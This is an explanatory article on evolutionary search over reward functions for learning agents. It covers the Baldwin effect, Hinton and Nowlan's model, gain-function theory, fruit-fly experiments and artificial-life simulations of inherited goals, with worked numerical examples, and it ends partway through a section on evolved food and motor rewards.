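# Evolutionary search over reward functions for learning agents

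## Rewards, fitness and the two loops of search

Evolutionary search over reward functions is a set of methods in machine learning and artificial life in which reward functions evolve and agents learn from them. A reward function turns an agent's experience into a number that the agent learns to increase. Each reward function in the population goes to an agent that spends its lifetime learning to obtain that reward. The experimenter or the rules of the simulated world then determine the agent's fitness, a separate measure such as the number of offspring it left, the amount of food it ate or its score on a task. Reward functions whose agents have high fitness stay in the population and produce altered copies, and the rest are removed.

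The model for this is animal life. A rat learns to get food and warmth and to avoid pain, not to maximize its number of descendants, and generations of selection have shaped what feels good to it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes two processes that run at different speeds: evolution slowly changes the internal reward, and learning quickly changes behaviour to obtain it. Biologists were interested in how the two interact long before anyone programmed it, mainly through the Baldwin effect, in which learning during life alters which genes selection favours. Engineers have a more practical motive, since a good reward is hard to write by hand and agents often learn poorly from the obvious one.

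### Reward, value, policy and fitness

A reinforcement learner observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. It isn't told which action was right, so it tries different actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward over the long run. Its current rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

It is easy to confuse the reward with a value estimate, which is the learner's own prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Opening a refrigerator feeds nobody, but it has a high value for someone who has learned what is inside. The reward function normally stays fixed for life, while value estimates change with every step. In Q-learning, an algorithm that several of these studies use, the learner keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ and revises it after every step:

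$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $b$ ranges over the actions available there. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. The reward enters this rule only at $r$, so a search over rewards can change that term and leave the rest of the learner alone. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, point out that most such algorithms assume almost nothing about the reward except perhaps that it is bounded, so the search can try almost any reward function.

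Fitness is a score for an agent's whole life, and the learning rule never uses it. In the foraging experiments in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, fitness is the number of meals eaten, whatever discount factor the learner applies to its rewards. The obvious task reward for such an agent is one given for each meal and for nothing else.

### The procedure

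A basic version of the search runs as follows.

1. Draw a set of candidate reward functions, at random or from a few hand-written ones.
2. Give each candidate to a fresh learner, one with no training, in an environment drawn from the range of environments that matter.
3. Let the learner live out its lifetime, a fixed amount of experience, with that reward as its only teacher.
4. Compute its fitness from the record of that life. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in other environments and take the average, because a single life may be lucky.
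5. Keep the rewards with the best averages and discard the rest.
6. Make new candidates by altering the survivors a little (mutation) or by combining parts of two of them (crossover), and go back to step 2.

The learning in step 3 is the inner loop. The whole cycle, which varies and selects rewards across generations, is the outer loop.

The aim of the search fits in one line, which goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*:

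$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,e \rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

$R$ is the set of all reward functions under consideration, and $r$ is one of them. $P$ is a probability distribution over environments, and $e$ is an environment drawn from it. $A(r)$ is the agent, with its particular learning algorithm, using $r$ as its reward. The angle brackets stand for that agent acting in that environment, and $h$ is the resulting history, the full record of what the agent observed and did. $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, the first over environments and the second over the histories that could occur by chance in one environment. The best reward, $r^{*}$, is the one with the highest average fitness. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), where "LLMs" are large language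 models, states its problem the same way but without the explicit average over environments.

If the task reward is in $R$, then $r^{*}$ does at least as well by definition, because it is the best reward in $R$. However, a real search samples only a small part of $R$ and may miss $r^{*}$. The guarantee also covers only the agent $A$, the lifetime and the distribution $P$ in the formula. A different reward may be best for a different learner.

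### An illustration with numbers

Why would any other reward beat the task reward, if meals are what counts? The following case is a constructed illustration, not an experiment.

A food box has two dials with ten positions each, and one of the 100 combinations opens it. The combination varies between environments, and all 100 are equally likely. On each attempt the agent sets both dials, and it hears a click if the first dial is correct. If both are correct, the agent gets a meal and the box locks again with the same combination. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime of 30 attempts.

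The learner starts with both dials at position 1 and turns the first dial by one position per attempt. After each full round of the first dial, it moves the second by one position. Once an attempt has yielded any reward, the learner turns only the second dial. Once an attempt has yielded a reward of 1 or more, it repeats that combination for the rest of its life.

Under the task reward, which gives 1 per meal, the learner has no reward to guide it until it happens on the full combination, which is equally likely at any attempt from the 1st to the 100th. In 70 of the 100 environments it doesn't find the combination within 30 attempts, and it averages 4.65 meals across all 100. If the reward function also gives 0.1 for the click, the learner finds the first dial's position after 5.5 attempts on average, then works through the second dial. It eats its first meal at attempt 10 on average and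 at attempt 19 at the latest, and it averages 21 meals.

| Reward | Average meals in 30 attempts | Average meals in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per meal (task reward) | 4.65 | 950.5 |
| 1 per meal, 0.1 per click | 21 | 991 |
| 1 per meal, 1 per click | 2.55 | 99.55 |

With 1,000 attempts, the advantage of the small click reward shrinks to about 4 per cent, because the learner has time to find the combination without it. Most of the advantage therefore depends on the short life. The size of the reward also matters. If the reward for a click is 1, the learner settles for clicking and, in nine environments out of ten, never eats. An outer loop that started with these three rewards would keep the middle one without using any explanation of why it works.

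The click is worth rewarding because it leads towards food in every environment, while each agent has to learn the combination for itself. Singh and colleagues hypothesise that the evolved reward captures what is regular across environments, and learning captures what is regular within one. They also cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best with a reward for descendants alone, and that intermediate rewards are useful only because agents lack that understanding. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* lists short lifetimes, distributions of environments and environments that change over time as three classes of problem where the search might be particularly useful.

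### How to write down a reward so that it can evolve

The outer loop needs rewards in a form it can alter, and the simplest is a table with one number for each kind of situation. Singh and colleagues used a table of seven numbers in one experiment, one for each possible combination of the agent's hunger and the state of two food boxes. Another form is a weighted sum of a few features. In their second experiment the reward was $\beta_F\phi_F + \beta_c\phi_c$, where $\phi_F$ is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $\phi_c$ is high when the agent does something it has not done lately in that state. The search could change only the two weights, $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$. Tables and short sums are easy to read, but they can express only what the experimenter thought to include.

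A neural network is less restricted but much harder to interpret. In Ackley and Littman's 1991 simulation, agents inherited an evaluation network that stayed fixed for life. Its output guided changes to a second network, which chose the actions.

Genetic programming is evolutionary search whose candidates are small computer programs. Mutation replaces a piece of a program, and crossover swaps pieces between two programs. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, encode each reward as a Python function that takes the state before an action, the action, the state after it and some extra information, and returns a number. They argue that random edits of this kind often produce code that is broken or makes no sense, so in their system one language model plans what to change and another writes the new code, with up to three more tries if the code fails a check.

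The last common form is a potential function, a score $\Phi(s)$ for each state. In their survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) describe a case where an evolution strategy tuned the weights of a neural network that served as the potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its task reward plus a shaping reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is meant to speed up learning. Over an endless life the shaping rewards cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so they leave the best policy unchanged. This guarantee is useful if the worry is that an added reward will distort the task. Singh and colleagues doubt its worth for agents that die, or reach the limits of their learning algorithm, before they get near the best policy. Such an agent may need a reward that changes what it is trying to do.

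### Where fitness comes from

In most of this work the experimenter defines $F$, which can be a count of meals or the score of a trained controller in test environments. $F$ need not refer to a task. Bolouri and colleagues, for example, keep a reward if the policy trained on it earns more of that reward than random behaviour or any other policy in the population. This rule selects for rewards that an agent can learn from and that require a distinct behaviour.

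The alternative is to have no explicit fitness formula. Agents live in a simulated world, die if they run out of energy or get eaten, and reproduce if they can, passing on their reward functions with their other genes. Steps 4 and 5 of the procedure are then unnecessary, because the surviving agents have already been selected. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when agents evolve together, the behaviour of some affects the fitness of others, so the best reward function for one agent shifts as its neighbours change. The $r^{*}$ in the formula above is then no longer a single, fixed target for the search.

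### What the offspring inherit

Step 2 requires a new learner every time. Bai and colleagues, discussing how to tune learning algorithms, call this arrangement Darwinian because the settings evolve but nothing a parent learned is passed on. In the Lamarckian arrangement, the next generation also inherits the learned network weights. Bai and colleagues consider the Darwinian arrangement inefficient because each generation discards the knowledge that earlier ones acquired.

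Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent Lamarckian example with simulated robots. They first train one policy on the original reward. In each generation, they draw a batch of altered rewards, train a copy of the current policy on each, and score the results in separate validation environments that return only a number. The networks from the best run become the starting point for every run in the next generation.

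This saves a lot of computation, but it changes what the score measures. A reward that wins in a late generation can improve a policy that was already good, but it may work poorly for training an agent from scratch. Showing that an evolved reward is good in itself requires training new agents on it.

### The cost

Each evaluation in the outer loop requires a complete training run in the inner loop. A modest search with 50 rewards per generation, 100 generations and 10 environments per reward therefore needs 50 × 100 × 10 = 50,000 training runs. If each run took an hour, the search would occupy one machine for almost six years, while training a single agent on the task reward would take an hour.

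Small environments make it feasible to evaluate many reward functions. In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. Lifetimes in the simpler condition lasted 10,000 steps, so the search required 10.8 million lifetimes and 108 billion steps for each setting of the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. The researchers searched near-exhaustively to see what good rewards look like and did not try to make the search efficient.

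Nobody can do that when the learner is a language model. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains eight policies per outer step for between 5 and 16 steps, so its search takes 40 to 128 inner runs, plus one more for the final policy. Halving the batch to four halved the compute used in the search with no loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper also suggests shortening the inner runs to save compute, but doesn't test this. As the dial example shows, the best reward depends on the length of the life, so a search over short lives may favour rewards that suit only short lives.

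Running the inner loops in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Abrantes and colleagues avoid that computation by replacing the outer loop with a fixed reward they designed, which tracks the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes. For methods that keep the outer loop, it is questionable whether comparing an evolved reward with the task reward is fair, because an evolved reward that does a few per cent better has used dozens or thousands of times as much training. The extra training makes sense only if many later learners can reuse the evolved reward or if the task reward fails outright.

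Studies of such searches differ in what they can establish. Mathematical models isolate the effect of learning on selection and yield firm results, but only under their assumptions. Simulations in which populations live and die can show which rewards arise when nobody chooses a fitness formula, though the causes are hard to identify. In small abstract worlds, the experimenter can calculate the true fitness of every state and measure how far an evolved reward departs from it. Gridworlds need so little compute that researchers can test thousands of candidates and compare them directly with the task reward. Researchers can test far fewer candidates with robots, deep networks and language models, but only this work can show whether the gains hold outside toy worlds.

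## Mathematical models of how learning changes evolution

In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed how behaviour that animals learn could become inborn in their descendants without Lamarckian inheritance. His main point, according to *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023), was that intelligent animals adapt within their lifetimes, which improves their chances of surviving and reproducing. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* calls the name "Baldwin effect" a misnomer, because Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Osborn had the same idea in the same year and because the name covers more than one effect.

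### Two claims under one name

The first claim is that some animals survive because they are born close to the behaviour their surroundings demand and learning makes up the difference. Baldwin's later statement *Organic Selection* describes generations whose members survive because they can be modified. The second claim is that the learned behaviour gradually becomes inborn. Over many generations, mutation and mating happen to produce animals that do from birth what others have to learn, and these animals leave more offspring because they avoid the time and risk of learning.

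The second claim depends on more conditions than the first. Downing (2004), in *Development and the Baldwin Effect*, lists three: the environment must stay nearly the same, learning must have a cost, and similar behaviour must come from similar genes. He doubts that the last condition holds for brains, because about 100 billion neurons develop from an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 genes (his figure), and no single behaviour maps to a gene. He suggests that a general talent could become inborn. For example, a child might inherit a good memory for sequences, but not knowledge of chess openings.

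Evidence for one claim therefore does not support the other. Dark-eyed juncos that colonised coastal California shifted their breeding season, and the biologists Yeh and Price credited this flexibility with helping the birds establish themselves. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) reply that nobody has shown the new season to be genetically fixed, so the case supports only the first claim.

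Cattell made a more basic objection in his *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*. He argued that if the ability to adapt is itself an inborn variation, Baldwin's process is just chance variation and natural selection, not a new factor. The later models support Cattell on the mechanism, since they contain only ordinary selection. The disagreement is about how fast selection works when the animals can learn.

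### Hinton and Nowlan's model

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built a deliberately extreme case. Each agent has a small neural network with 20 possible connections. For each connection, one gene either sets it correctly, sets it incorrectly or leaves it to be learned. The network is useful only if all 20 connections are right, so a search through the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible networks has no partial success to guide it.

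An agent's lifetime is 1,000 trials. On each trial it sets all its learnable connections at random. If this produces the good network, the agent stops guessing and keeps it. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. With $n$ standing for the number of trials left after success, the agent's fitness is

$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,n}{1000}$$

An agent born with the good network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. A child takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other after that. It inherits nothing that either parent learned, so a learnable gene is still learnable in the child.

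Consider an agent with 10 learnable genes and the other 10 right. Each guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in $2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. More generally, an agent with $q$ learnable genes and the rest right uses on average

$$\bar t = 2^{q}\left[1-(1-2^{-q})^{1000}\right]$$

trials, if a life without success counts as 1,000. For $q=10$ this is 638.5 trials, which leaves 361.5, and the average fitness is $1 + 19 \times 361.5/1000 = 7.87$. For $q=5$, each guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 32. The agent needs 32 trials on average, has 968 left, and reaches an average fitness of 19.39.

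| Learnable genes (the rest right) | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.14 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.39 |
| 0 | born with it | 20 |

Without learning, fitness is 20 for the one good combination of genes and 1 for every other. With learning, fitness rises gradually towards the good combination. An agent with half of the required genes and no wrong ones already leaves far more offspring than its neighbours. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

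Selection can start from only a few agents that are able to succeed. Hinton and Nowlan started with 1,000 agents, and each gene had a probability of one half of being learnable, one quarter of being right and one quarter of being wrong. An agent could succeed only if it had no wrong genes, which had a probability of $0.75^{20}$, so about three agents in the first generation could succeed. They would have about 13 learnable genes on average, and an agent with 13 has an average fitness of 2.1, roughly twice that of the rest of the population. *How to Shift Bias* gives the average fitness after 50 generations as about 11.6 with learning, against an expected value of about 1 without it.

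The model supports Baldwin's first claim better than his second. Wrong genes disappear, but many learnable genes remain. Going from ten learnable genes to nine raises average fitness from 7.87 to 11.65, a gain of 48 per cent, while going from five to four raises it by 1.6 per cent. Once agents learn quickly, making the last few connections inborn adds little fitness, so selection for it is weak.

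### Did the population need learning?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that a search without learning never solved the problem. They thought it couldn't, because mating would break up the combination in any agent that happened to have all 20 right genes. They estimated that such an agent would have less than one equally good child on average.

Santos and colleagues show that this estimate is wrong. When the good agent mates with a random one, the child may get nearly all its genes from the good parent if the crossover point falls near one end. Averaged over the 19 possible points, about one mating in 19 produces another good agent. Because the good agent has 20 times the fitness of the others, in a large population it takes part in about 40 matings per generation. It therefore has about two good children, and the combination spreads.

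They then ran the search with 1,000 agents that could not learn. The good combination took over the population in 14 of 100 runs, within 150 generations. In a larger set of runs, it succeeded 17 per cent of the time, taking 174 generations on average when it did. Runs failed mostly because the population lost one of the right genes by chance, and the simulation had no mutation to bring it back. With about 10,000 agents, success was almost certain. With 100,000, it took 28 generations on average, similar to the time taken by the population that could learn.

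José Fontanari, one of the three, was also correcting his own earlier work. In 1990 he and Ronny Meir calculated that an infinite asexual population without learning would need about 520 million generations. They assumed that all the genes in the population were reshuffled at random in every generation, but asexual offspring inherit their genes together. The corrected figure is 15 generations.

This refutes the claim that the problem cannot be solved without learning, but at Hinton and Nowlan's own population size learning is still much faster and more reliable. The remaining dispute is about whether learning saves resources. Hinton and Nowlan claimed that one learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism. Santos and colleagues calculate that 1,000 agents with 1,000 trials each, a million guesses per generation, do about as well as 100,000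 agents that don't learn, so one extra agent is worth about ten guesses. By that count, learning is more efficient if a guess takes less than a tenth of the resources needed to produce and test an agent, which is plausible for an animal but less obviously true in a computer.

The speed-up also depends on the settings. Half of the genes in the first generation are learnable, so each agent has ten learnable genes and 1,024 combinations to try, almost exactly the 1,000 trials in a lifetime. If the network has 30 connections and the lifetime stays the same, a population with learning needs more than 1,000 generations, regardless of its size. Santos and colleagues say that these results don't make the Baldwin effect unlikely in nature, but they do remove the need for it in its best-known example.

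### How learning can slow evolution

Learning can also protect bad genes from selection. The biologist Papaj simulated insects adapting to an environment with only one host plant. An insect is born with a response $x$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and each learning trial closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Its fitness is $1-(1-\bar z)^2$, where $\bar z$ is its average response over its life.

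If two insects are born with responses of 0.2 and 0.8 and can't learn, their fitness values are 0.36 and 0.96, and the better one leaves 2.7 times as many offspring. If both instead learn over 100 trials at a learning rate of 0.06, their average responses rise to 0.87 and 0.97, and their fitness values rise to 0.982 and 0.999. The better insect's advantage is now less than 2 per cent, so selection between them is very weak and the innate response evolves more slowly.

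Giles Mayley named this the hiding effect. He thought learning could also guide evolution, and *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) cites his work on rugged fitness landscapes, where many small peaks can trap a population, as an example. In 2000, Ancel challenged the general claim that learning speeds up evolution, in a paper whose title refers to undermining the "Baldwin expediting effect". The shape of the fitness peak alone can reverse the result. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which plasticity, the ability of one genotype to develop or behave in several ways, slows evolution on a bell-shaped peak $e^{-x^2}$ but speeds it up on $e^{-x^4}$, which has a flatter top and steeper sides.

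In *How adaptive learning affects evolution*, Sznajder, Sabelis and Egas trace such contradictions to three choices modellers make: how learning changes behaviour, how behaviour translates into fitness, and over what period they measure the speed of evolution.

### The gain function

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, found a single condition that covers many of these cases. Let $x$ be an inherited value, scaled so that a higher $x$ is fitter. Let $f(x)$ be the fitness of an agent that doesn't learn and $f_l(x)$ the fitness of the same agent if it does. The gain function is the ratio

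$$g(x)=\frac{f_l(x)}{f(x)}$$

Learning speeds evolution if $g$ rises with $x$, slows it if $g$ falls, and makes no difference if $g$ is constant. The effect therefore depends on which individuals gain most from learning, relative to the fitness they already had.

The reason is visible in the formula for the average after selection. If parents reproduce in proportion to fitness, the expected average of $x$ among their offspring is

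$$\bar x^{*}=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,f(x_i)}{\sum_i f(x_i)}$$

Learning multiplies each weight $f(x_i)$ by $g(x_i)$. If $g$ is larger for high values of $x$, this shifts weight towards them and the average moves further. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the average, because the number cancels.

Learning slows evolution in Papaj's insects. It multiplies the fitness of an insect born at 0.2 by 2.73, but that of an insect born at 0.8 by only 1.04. In a population with equal numbers of the two, the average inborn value starts at 0.5. One generation of selection raises it to 0.636 without learning and to 0.503 with it.

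Hinton and Nowlan's agents are a case of speeding. To compare like with like, Paenke and colleagues give each learnable connection a starting setting, which an agent without learning is stuck with. If any of these settings is wrong, its fitness is 1. An agent with ten learnable genes then has a gain of 7.87, and one with five has a gain of 19.39. In an equal mixture of the two, the average number of learnable genes is 7.5. Selection leaves it at 7.5 without learning and lowers it to 6.4 with learning, before any reshuffling of genes. (The sum that Paenke and colleagues print omits agents that never succeed, which lowers the first gain to 7.49 but leaves the direction as it was.)

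If learning moves every agent the same distance towards the ideal and fitness follows an S-shaped curve, the condition implies that learning slows evolution along the whole curve. Simulations with 100 agents confirmed this. On the lower part of the curve, where the slope gets steeper, better agents gain more fitness from the same step, but evolution still slows because their gain is smaller in proportion to the fitness they already had. With a step of 0.25, an agent at $-3$ goes from 0.047 to 0.060, a gain of 27 per cent, while an agent at 0 goes from 0.50 to 0.56, a gain of only 12 per cent. Whether this kind of learning speeds up evolution depends on whether the logarithm of fitness curves upwards.

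When Paenke and colleagues instead let agents that were born fitter learn more, learning first sped up evolution and then slowed it down. The gain function could predict this pattern only approximately. Its predictions are exact only for one generation at a time, in a population climbing a single slope. An earlier version by Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007) needed approximations and a symmetric population, but the 2009 proof does not. Neither version can predict how long a population takes to cross a valley between two peaks.

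### Fruit flies

Mery and Kawecki tested how learning affects evolution in fruit flies. They let the flies lay eggs on pineapple or orange and bred the next generation only from eggs on one of the two fruits. In half of the experiments, they first added a bitter chemical to one fruit for a few hours so that the flies could learn to avoid it. The table gives the percentage of eggs that flies laid on the selected fruit when neither fruit contained the chemical, at the start and after 23 generations.

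| Selected fruit | Start | Evolved without learning | Evolved with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped evolution up in one case and slowed it down in the other. Paenke and colleagues attribute the difference to the flies' initial preference. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the other one, and a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. The gain from learning should therefore rise as the preference for the right fruit increases to some intermediate level, then fall.

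This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Without any learning, selection moved the flies 14 points towards orange and only 6 towards pineapple, so the fruits probably differ in ways other than the starting preference. Paenke and colleagues' simulation reproduces the pattern, but they chose the shape of the gain function to fit their explanation. They call the fly study the first biological experiment to demonstrate the Baldwin effect, but Santos and colleagues, writing five years later, still see no clear empirical evidence for it. The experiment does show that learning can change how fast an inborn preference evolves. Because the experimenters decided which eggs would hatch into the next generation, it isn't evidence that learning can keep alive a population that would otherwise die out.

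### Where the reward comes from

All these models assume that learning moves in the right direction. In Papaj's simulation, a formula moves every insect towards the ideal response. In Hinton and Nowlan's, the program signals when an agent has found the good network, and the agent then stops guessing. In effect, every agent has a reward function that agrees completely with fitness from the first generation on.

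Learning helps evolution in this model mainly because agents recognise the good network and stop guessing. If they benefited from the good network while they had it but couldn't recognise it, they would go on guessing. An agent with ten learnable genes would then have the good network in about one trial out of 1,000. If each such trial still added 19/1000 to fitness, the agent's average fitness would be 1.02 instead of 7.87. With five learnable genes, it would be 1.59 instead of 19.39. Fitness would therefore rise much less as the number of learnable genes fell, so guessing alone would do little to help evolution.

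Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that learning works only if the organism can recognise success, or at least improvement, so this ability "must precede the Baldwin effect". They add that some properties that are now genetically fixed may once have been behavioural goals of the organism's ancestors. On this view, goals evolve first, learning then finds behaviour that meets them, and that behaviour later becomes inborn, but their model begins at the learning step.

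The fruit flies had the same kind of help, because they already disliked the bitter taste and the experimenters put it on the fruit they were selecting against. If the experimenters had put it on the other fruit, the flies would presumably have learned to lay their eggs on the fruit from which no eggs would be used. The gain function allows for this because its definition doesn't require learning to raise fitness, but it takes the result of learning as given and doesn't model what taught the agent. To study the origin of the reward, a model has to let the inner signal itself vary and be inherited, as Ackley and Littman's simulation did in 1991 and Batali and Grundy's abstract worlds did later.

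### Evolving the starting network

Recent work applies Hinton and Nowlan's idea to neural networks that learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each connection in small steps to reduce an error. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) evolve the network an agent starts with but keep the reward fixed. In one of their two tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network gets a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays upright, and this reward both trains the network and serves as its fitness. In the other, matching items such as a canary with their attributes, the network learns from correct answers.

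In each generation, every network trains briefly, and the three that perform best afterward become the parents. Their offspring inherit the parents' connection weights from before training, with random noise added, so inheritance is Darwinian.

After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 steps, no better than the 6.9 steps of untrained networks. Ordinary gradient training and ordinary evolution both reached the maximum of 1,000. The evolved networks did push the cart in the same direction as the successful ones more often than chance would explain. On the second task, their error did not fall over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Vazquez then trained these networks for longer, they reached the required accuracy after 148 passes through the data, while networks without this evolution needed 1,597.

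The two results are consistent because each network's lifetime during evolution was only 100 training passes. Evolution produced faster learners, but even those in the last generation stopped training before they had learned the task.

With 100 networks per generation, the search in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* used 40 million passes through the data to save about 1,450 per network, so its result would have to be reused some 28,000 times to save as many passes as the search used. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to selection. In the public reviews, one reviewer asks for a version that alternates short training with random noise, without selection. The other considers the algorithm a rediscovery, close to ES-MAML, a 2020 method that uses evolution to find networks that learn quickly, and to *Meta-Learning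 by the Baldwin Effect* (2018). eLife published the work as a reviewed preprint, without revision, and its editors call the evidence "incomplete".

The second reviewer also suggests that the networks may have evolved to start with a distinct internal pattern for every item, so that training only has to attach the right attributes to each. This inherited advantage would lie in how the network represents the world, and it would help only while the experimenters kept supplying the correct answers.

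## Simulated populations selected only by birth and death

The learning signal was given in the mathematical models, but in the following simulations agents inherit their reward functions, and selection happens through births and deaths. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) note that births in this arrangement don't depend on deaths, so a population can grow, shrink or disappear. They also note that agents have some control over evolution, because their behaviour determines whether and when they reproduce.

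### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents lived in a grid world alongside organisms that didn't adapt, including plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent sensed and output a single number rating how good the situation was. This network stayed fixed for the agent's life. The action network chose the agent's moves, and learning changed its weights from their inherited starting values.

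The learning signal was the change in evaluation from one step to the next. If $E(s_t)$ is the output of the evaluation network in the situation at time $t$, the signal is

$$r_t = E(s_t) - E(s_{t-1})$$

Learning makes a move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rises after it, and less likely if the evaluation falls. If an agent's evaluation network gives 0.2 for empty ground and 0.7 for a plant in the next cell, stepping up to a plant yields a signal of +0.5, whether or not the agent then eats it. An agent that inherits the opposite values learns to walk away from food just as efficiently.

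The formula has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward with a discount factor of 1. But a shaping reward is added to a task reward, and Ackley and Littman's agents have no task reward. If an agent inherits a bad evaluation network, nothing it experiences can correct its goals, and only selection can remove them from the population. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, by contrast, every agent can recognise success from the start.

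Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one. This makes sense, since selection never improves the goals of agents that only learn, and agents that only evolve can't change the behaviour they were born with.

The size of the advantage depends on how the agents are built. *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 4,000 independent trials in a rebuilt version of this world, including survival statistics that the original study lacked. It compares neural networks with decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules whose conditions can be partly met, so that learning can adjust them gradually. Agents with decision lists survived about 202 steps longer on average than agents with neural networks. Even agents that used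 decision lists and only learned survived about 74 steps longer than agents that used neural networks and both learned and evolved, so in this world a better form of action rule can help survival more than adding evolution to a worse one.

### The long case study and shielding

Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. To find out which genes mattered at different times, they looked at how fast the genes changed. Mutations accumulate freely in a gene that doesn't affect survival. If the gene matters, agents with harmful mutations in it leave fewer offspring, so it changes slowly. A slowly changing gene is therefore probably under selection.

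The Baldwin effect should change these rates over time. At first, agents rely on learning, so selection preserves the evaluation genes that set their goals. As good behaviour becomes inborn, selection also acts on the action genes, and the evaluation genes matter less. Ackley and Littman attribute part of the population's success to the Baldwin effect. They link the population's extinction to shielding, in which selection on one set of genes weakens because another part of the agent already secures good behaviour. If agents are born with the right behaviour, mutations can spoil their inherited goals without much immediate harm.

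A constructed example shows how strong shielding can be and how it can fail. When an agent meets a predator, it flees with probability $p$. If it doesn't flee, the predator kills it one time in five. After each meeting that the agent survives, learning raises $p$ by $0.2\,p(1-p)$ if the agent inherited an aversion to predators, and lowers it by the same amount if it inherited an attraction. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes learning slow when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, just as learning is usually slow in a neural network with an output near its limit.

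| Inborn chance of fleeing | Meetings in a lifetime | Survival with aversion | Survival with attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 10 | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 20 | 99% | 72% |

Without a strong instinct, agents with the right goal are about two and a half times as likely to survive as those with the wrong one. With the instinct, they are only about 4 per cent more likely to survive, so selection against the wrong goal is weak and mutations can spread it. The wrong goal becomes harmful again if lives get longer or predators become more common, because agents then have time to unlearn the instinct. A population can therefore look well adapted for many generations while most of its members have a goal that would kill them under slightly different conditions.

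In shielding, good inborn behaviour covers up a bad learning signal. This is the reverse of the hiding effect, in which learning covers up bad inborn behaviour. A population without learning would not have this hidden weakness, because wrong goals can do harm only if agents learn from them.

The case study follows a single population, so it can show that the Baldwin effect and shielding occur in a world like this, but not how often they do. It also does not establish whether a population with fixed instincts would have lasted longer.

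### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, replaced the evaluation network with two inherited numbers, which makes the evolved reward much easier to read. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled, two-dimensional world by applying force on the left and right. At each step an agent receives the reward

$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

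where $n$ is the number of food items it has just eaten and $|a|$ is the size of its motor output. The weights $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$ are its genes. They start near zero in the first generation, and each child receives its parent's values with some random noise added. The noise is usually small but occasionally produces a large jump. Every newborn gets a neural network with random weights and has to learn how to behave from scratch, so inheritance is Darwinian.

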